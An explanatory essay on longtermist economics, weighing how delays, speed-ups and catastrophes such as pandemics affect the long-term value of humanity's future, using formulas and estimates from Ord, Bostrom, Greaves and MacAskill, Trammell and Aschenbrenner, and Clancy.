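Bostrom concluded that people who want as much happiness as possible should put safety ahead of the fastest possible progress. Extinction would end a future that might last billions of years, while a delay would take only a few years from it. If humanity would otherwise live at a constant level for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten million of those years, so it would justify a delay of that length.

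The conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks instead when people alive today should want AI that far exceeds human abilities. They will die of old age if nothing changes, so he compares developing such AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for them. Delays are therefore much worse for people alive today than for humanity as a whole.

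### The value of the future as an area

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, provides formulas for such comparisons. He imagines a curve showing how good things are for humanity at each moment. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve. If v̄ is the average height of the curve and τ is the number of years humanity has left, then

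V = v̄·τ

The height could measure total happiness, or it could include knowledge and art, depending on the reader's ethics. The method requires only that value can be added up over time, so it doesn't suit someone who cares about the average well-being of everyone who will ever live.

Ord calls a change that brings all later progress forward by δt years an advancement. Suppose the date of humanity's end is fixed, perhaps because an asteroid will hit the Earth. Humanity then skips δt years at today's level, v0, and gains δt years at the final level, vτ. The change in the value of the future is about

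δV ≈ (vτ − v0)·δt

Now suppose the end date moves with progress, because some future invention will destroy humanity soon after its discovery. Humanity still skips δt years at today's level, but it gets nothing in return:

δV ≈ −v0·δt

A delay is an advancement with a negative δt, so it does harm if the end date is fixed and adds a little value if the end date moves back with it. Neither formula includes the length of the future, because everything between the two ends of the curve still happens, only earlier or later.

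In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord counts nuclear war and running out of resources too early among the endings that progress could bring forward. The timing of asteroids, supervolcanoes and the death of the sun doesn't depend on progress. He is not arguing that progress is bad. He objects that the usual economic case for it assumes an endless future, and so leaves out the possibility that progress could bring humanity's end forward.

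A speed-up makes all later progress faster by a factor γt. With γt = 1.01, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. If the end date is fixed, the change in value is about

δV ≈ (vτ − v̄)·(1 − 1/γt)·τ

This formula does include τ, because the lead keeps growing. A 1 percent speed-up puts humanity 1 year ahead after a century and 100 years ahead after ten thousand years. If the end date moves with progress, the speed-up shortens the future, and the change is −v̄·(1 − 1/γt)·τ.

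### Level effects and growth effects on Ord's curve

In Ord's terms, a level loss during steady growth is a delay. At 2 percent growth, a permanent 5 percent loss of output delays everything by about 2.6 years. A negative growth effect is a slow-down, which is a speed-up with γt below 1. If growth is 1.9 percent instead of 2, γt is 0.95, so an economy needs 100 years to make the progress it would otherwise have made in 95.

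The match is imperfect because Ord's curve measures value rather than output, and a recession may delay new factories without delaying new laws or moral ideas. A shock that destroys something irreplaceable can leave humanity worse off even after growth ends. Ord calls such a loss a diminution if it is permanent and proportional, and the total value lost grows with τ.

In a simple example, each year is worth 1 today and 10 at the end of humanity's future. If the end date is fixed, a shock that delays progress by 2.5 years adds 2.5 years worth 1 each and removes 2.5 years worth 10 each. The net loss is 9 × 2.5 = 22.5, or a little over two of the best years. The table compares this delay with other changes. In some rows, value rises in a straight line for 1,000 years and then stays at 10, and in one row it rises until the end.

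| Change | Humanity lasts 10,000 years | Humanity lasts 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-year delay, fixed end date | −22.5 | −22.5 |
| 2.5-year delay, end date moves with progress | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Progress 5% slower for good, value stops rising after 1,000 years | −237 | −237 |
| Progress 5% slower for good, value rises until the end | −2,250 | −225,000 |
| Chance of survival 1 in 1,000 lower, value stops rising after 1,000 years | −96 | −9,996 |

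A slow-down does more harm in a longer future only if value is still rising for much of that time. The two slow-down rows, which also assume a fixed end date, illustrate this. If value stops rising after 1,000 years, a 5 percent slow-down makes the rise take 53 years longer and causes no further loss. The loss is about ten times that from the delay, but it is the same whether humanity lasts ten thousand years or a million.

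Extinction differs from a delay because it would eliminate both the period of growth and the plateau that follows. In the example, the 2.5-year delay does as much harm as a 1-in-4,200 chance of extinction if humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, and a 1-in-444,000 chance if it would otherwise last a million years.

The main exception is a future in which value grows exponentially until the end. The last years then hold so much of the total value that losing a few of them is a serious loss. With growth rate g, a delay of d years costs about a fraction g·d of the total, which is 5 percent for a 2.5-year delay at 2 percent growth. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long, and the physical limits on output are another reason for doubt.

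### Would the lost progress have happened anyway?

Ord's main doubt about speed-ups is that most would have happened eventually. Farming sped up human progress enormously, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world. If nobody had started farming in the Fertile Crescent, somebody would have done so elsewhere, so the people who started it there only brought progress forward. Historians disagree more about whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened if it had not begun in Britain. Ord's best candidate for a speed-up that depended on chance is the phonetic alphabet, which people may have invented only once.

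The same reasoning applies to losses. If a pandemic kills the chemist who would have discovered a drug, another chemist will probably discover it later, and patients will go without it in the meantime. A temporary slowdown in progress is also only a delay.

A one-off shock therefore causes a true slow-down only if it permanently removes something that progress needs and nobody would replace. A lasting worldwide fall in birth rates might do this, since semi-endogenous growth depends on a growing number of researchers. A slow-down in a single country probably would not, because it can copy other countries' discoveries. Ord adds that nobody could expect to find a 1 percent speed-up in the noisy historical record, and the same is true of a small slow-down.

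### Does progress matter much to the distant future?

In a 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill listed faster progress among the ways to help the distant future, but they were lukewarm about it. They expected well-being to level off within the next few thousand years, so the gain from bringing progress forward would be modest if the population stayed about the same size. It would be enormous if people settled the galaxy. With 10^17 people living lives ten times as good as ours, one extra year would be worth more than 100,000 times the whole lives of everyone alive today. In the revised version, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) rest their argument on preventing extinction and shaping advanced AI instead.

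Delays may also matter little because humanity itself creates most of the dangers that could end it. Slower progress postpones engineered viruses, but it also postpones the vaccines and detectors that would stop them. On this view, the outcome depends on the order in which dangers and protections arrive, and delaying everything leaves that order unchanged.

Natural dangers such as asteroids are an exception, because their timing doesn't depend on technological progress. But they are rare: Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1-in-870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. A 2.5-year delay in building defences would therefore add less than 1 in 348,000 to the total risk.

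### Could a delay make extinction more likely?

Supporters of faster progress reply that delay also prolongs existing dangers. Many of them belong to progress studies, a field that Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison called for in 2019. When a Progress Forum reader asked for *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, the answer cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's work on growth and risk. His original paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, concluded that even a short period of stagnation substantially reduces humanity's chance of long-run survival.

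In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version, each level of technology A carries some yearly risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, δ(A). The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the yearly risk added up over all time. Adding it up by level of technology instead gives

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where dA/dt is the speed of progress at each level. Faster progress makes every term smaller, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. A temporary burst of progress helps only if the risk eventually falls toward zero fast enough for the total to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain with or without the burst, although a permanent speed-up can sometimes make survival possible.

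Suppose the risk is now 1 in 1,000 a year and will eventually vanish. A shock that halts progress for 2.5 years adds 0.25 percent to X and lowers the chance of survival by about a quarter of a percent. In the example above, where value stops rising after 1,000 years, this reduces expected value by about 240 in the 10,000-year future and 25,000 in the million-year one. The direct loss from the delay was only 22.5. If the yearly risk is that high, the main harm from a delay is the extra time spent in danger.

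Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the risk might fall. In their model the yearly risk is proportional to A^α·x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that a society allows itself, and β is larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, a society that doubles its technology and spends the whole gain on safety keeps its old living standard and halves its risk. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they choose more safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the newest version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may well be high.

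The philosopher David Thorstad considers this the best argument that today's dangers are temporary, but doesn't accept it. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objects that the model ties risk to consumption, while the worst risks plausibly come from new technology. A society could become rich and cautious and still face a steady supply of new weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that his criticism applies to an earlier draft and that their current model withstands it.

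The disagreement with Ord is about where the danger comes from. Nuclear arsenals are dangerous for as long as they exist, so a delay in reaching a safer world means more years of exposure. An experiment that might go catastrophically wrong is dangerous only once, so postponing it doesn't change the odds and gives humanity a few more years before it faces the risk. Technologies can be dangerous in both ways, since creating a deadly virus is a single event but the knowledge of how to create it remains a danger afterward.

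Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that everything speeds up or slows down together. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Real shocks almost never affect everything equally. The Second World War sped up the development of the atomic bomb, which was built before any agreement to control it, while COVID-19 sped up vaccines and slowed much other research. Such changes in the order of discoveries could matter more than the delay.

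In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2023) tries to quantify the trade-off for biology. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If new biological dangers add less than about 0.15 percent to yearly mortality and can't end civilization, faster science is worth the risk. But the result can reverse when he includes the small chance that they do end civilization. He uses forecasts from a tournament of 170 people, half of them experts on the risks and half superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting near-term events. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that it's better not to speed up science if the future is worth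 more than 100 years of present welfare, and the superforecasters' figures make that threshold vastly higher.

### When a shock does more than delay

Greaves and MacAskill call a condition of the world persistent if the world, once in it, would probably stay there for an extremely long time. A shock changes the long-term path if it pushes the world into a persistent condition that it would otherwise have avoided. If it doesn't, its effects fade, as those of the bombing of Japanese cities did.

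Extinction is the clearest case of a change to humanity's long-term path. A collapse of civilization counts as one only if nobody ever rebuilds. If value in the example stays at today's level for 1,000 years before progress resumes, the loss is 9,000, which is about 9 percent of the value of the 10,000-year future but less than 0.1 percent of the value of the million-year one. The collapse would be a catastrophe for the generations who live through it in either case.

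People could fail to rebuild if a small population found too few new ideas, or if the most accessible fuels and ores were already gone. But they would inherit books, tools and crops that their ancestors took thousands of years to develop. Europe kept its farming and writing after losing up to half its people to the Black Death. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that rebuilding would itself be dangerous. If a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century again. If this happened enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

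Shocks can also change institutions. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a third world war could lead to a world government, much as the Second World War led to the United Nations. Most bad governments in history eventually lost a war, fell to a revolution or gave way to competition from better-run neighbours. A world government would have no neighbours to defeat or outcompete it, and surveillance and automated police might prevent a revolution, so its initial values could last a very long time. Their other example is climate change, which might slow growth indefinitely, though they say it is unclear whether the damage would be permanent or end once people had adapted.

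Ord's question about what would have happened anyway applies here too. If the world was heading for a single government regardless, the war only made it happen sooner, unless the war also changed what kind of government emerged. A change in values has a lasting effect on humanity's path only if it survives until values stop changing, if they ever do. The same shock could therefore matter much more if it came shortly before that point than if it came centuries earlier.

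### Could a pandemic do this?

No pandemic in recorded history has come close to wiping out humanity. Our species has survived about 300,000 years of natural diseases, which is one reason to think the natural risk of extinction is low. But we can't use that record to estimate the risk from viruses that people design to be both deadly and contagious. According to Clancy, the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the laboratory work, and advances in AI could make that work much easier.

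Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 4 percent among superforecasters and 10.25 percent among experts. For natural pathogens, the medians were 3.62 and 8.14 percent. Such a pandemic would be at least five times as deadly as COVID-19 was in its first two years, but it would leave up to 99 percent of people alive, so by itself it would be a level shock.

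Estimates of extinction risk are much less certain. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) cite a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that uses three methods to estimate the chance that a pandemic will wipe out humanity in the next century, with results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the highest estimate because its method is flawed, and average the other two to get about 1 in 22,000. In the example, a risk of that size means an expected loss of about 4 in the 10,000-year future and 454 in the million-year one, compared with 22.5 for a certain 2.5-year delay. Whether the delay or the extinction risk matters more therefore depends on how long humanity could last and on the size of the risk, for which estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

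There are reasons to think that even an engineered pandemic would leave survivors. Some people live on remote islands, some would be naturally resistant, and the rest would avoid one another once they saw how deadly the disease was. An attacker could try to get around these defences by releasing several diseases at once, or one that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms. Whether the survivors could rebuild is as uncertain as after any other collapse.

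A pandemic is less likely to lock in bad values or institutions than to delay progress. Most governments that took emergency powers during COVID-19 gave them up within a few years. The Black Death may have helped end serfdom in western Europe, but lords in eastern Europe tightened it. No pandemic has produced an institution that later generations could not change.

COVID-19 could still affect the distant future by changing the risk from future pandemics. World output is about 3 percent below its pre-pandemic path, a delay of roughly one year. By Ord's reasoning, if humanity has a million years ahead of it, a one-year delay is about as bad as a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of extinction. The pandemic could easily have changed that chance by more than this, in either direction. Scientists learned to develop a vaccine in less than a year, but potential attackers also saw how much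 disruption a virus can cause.
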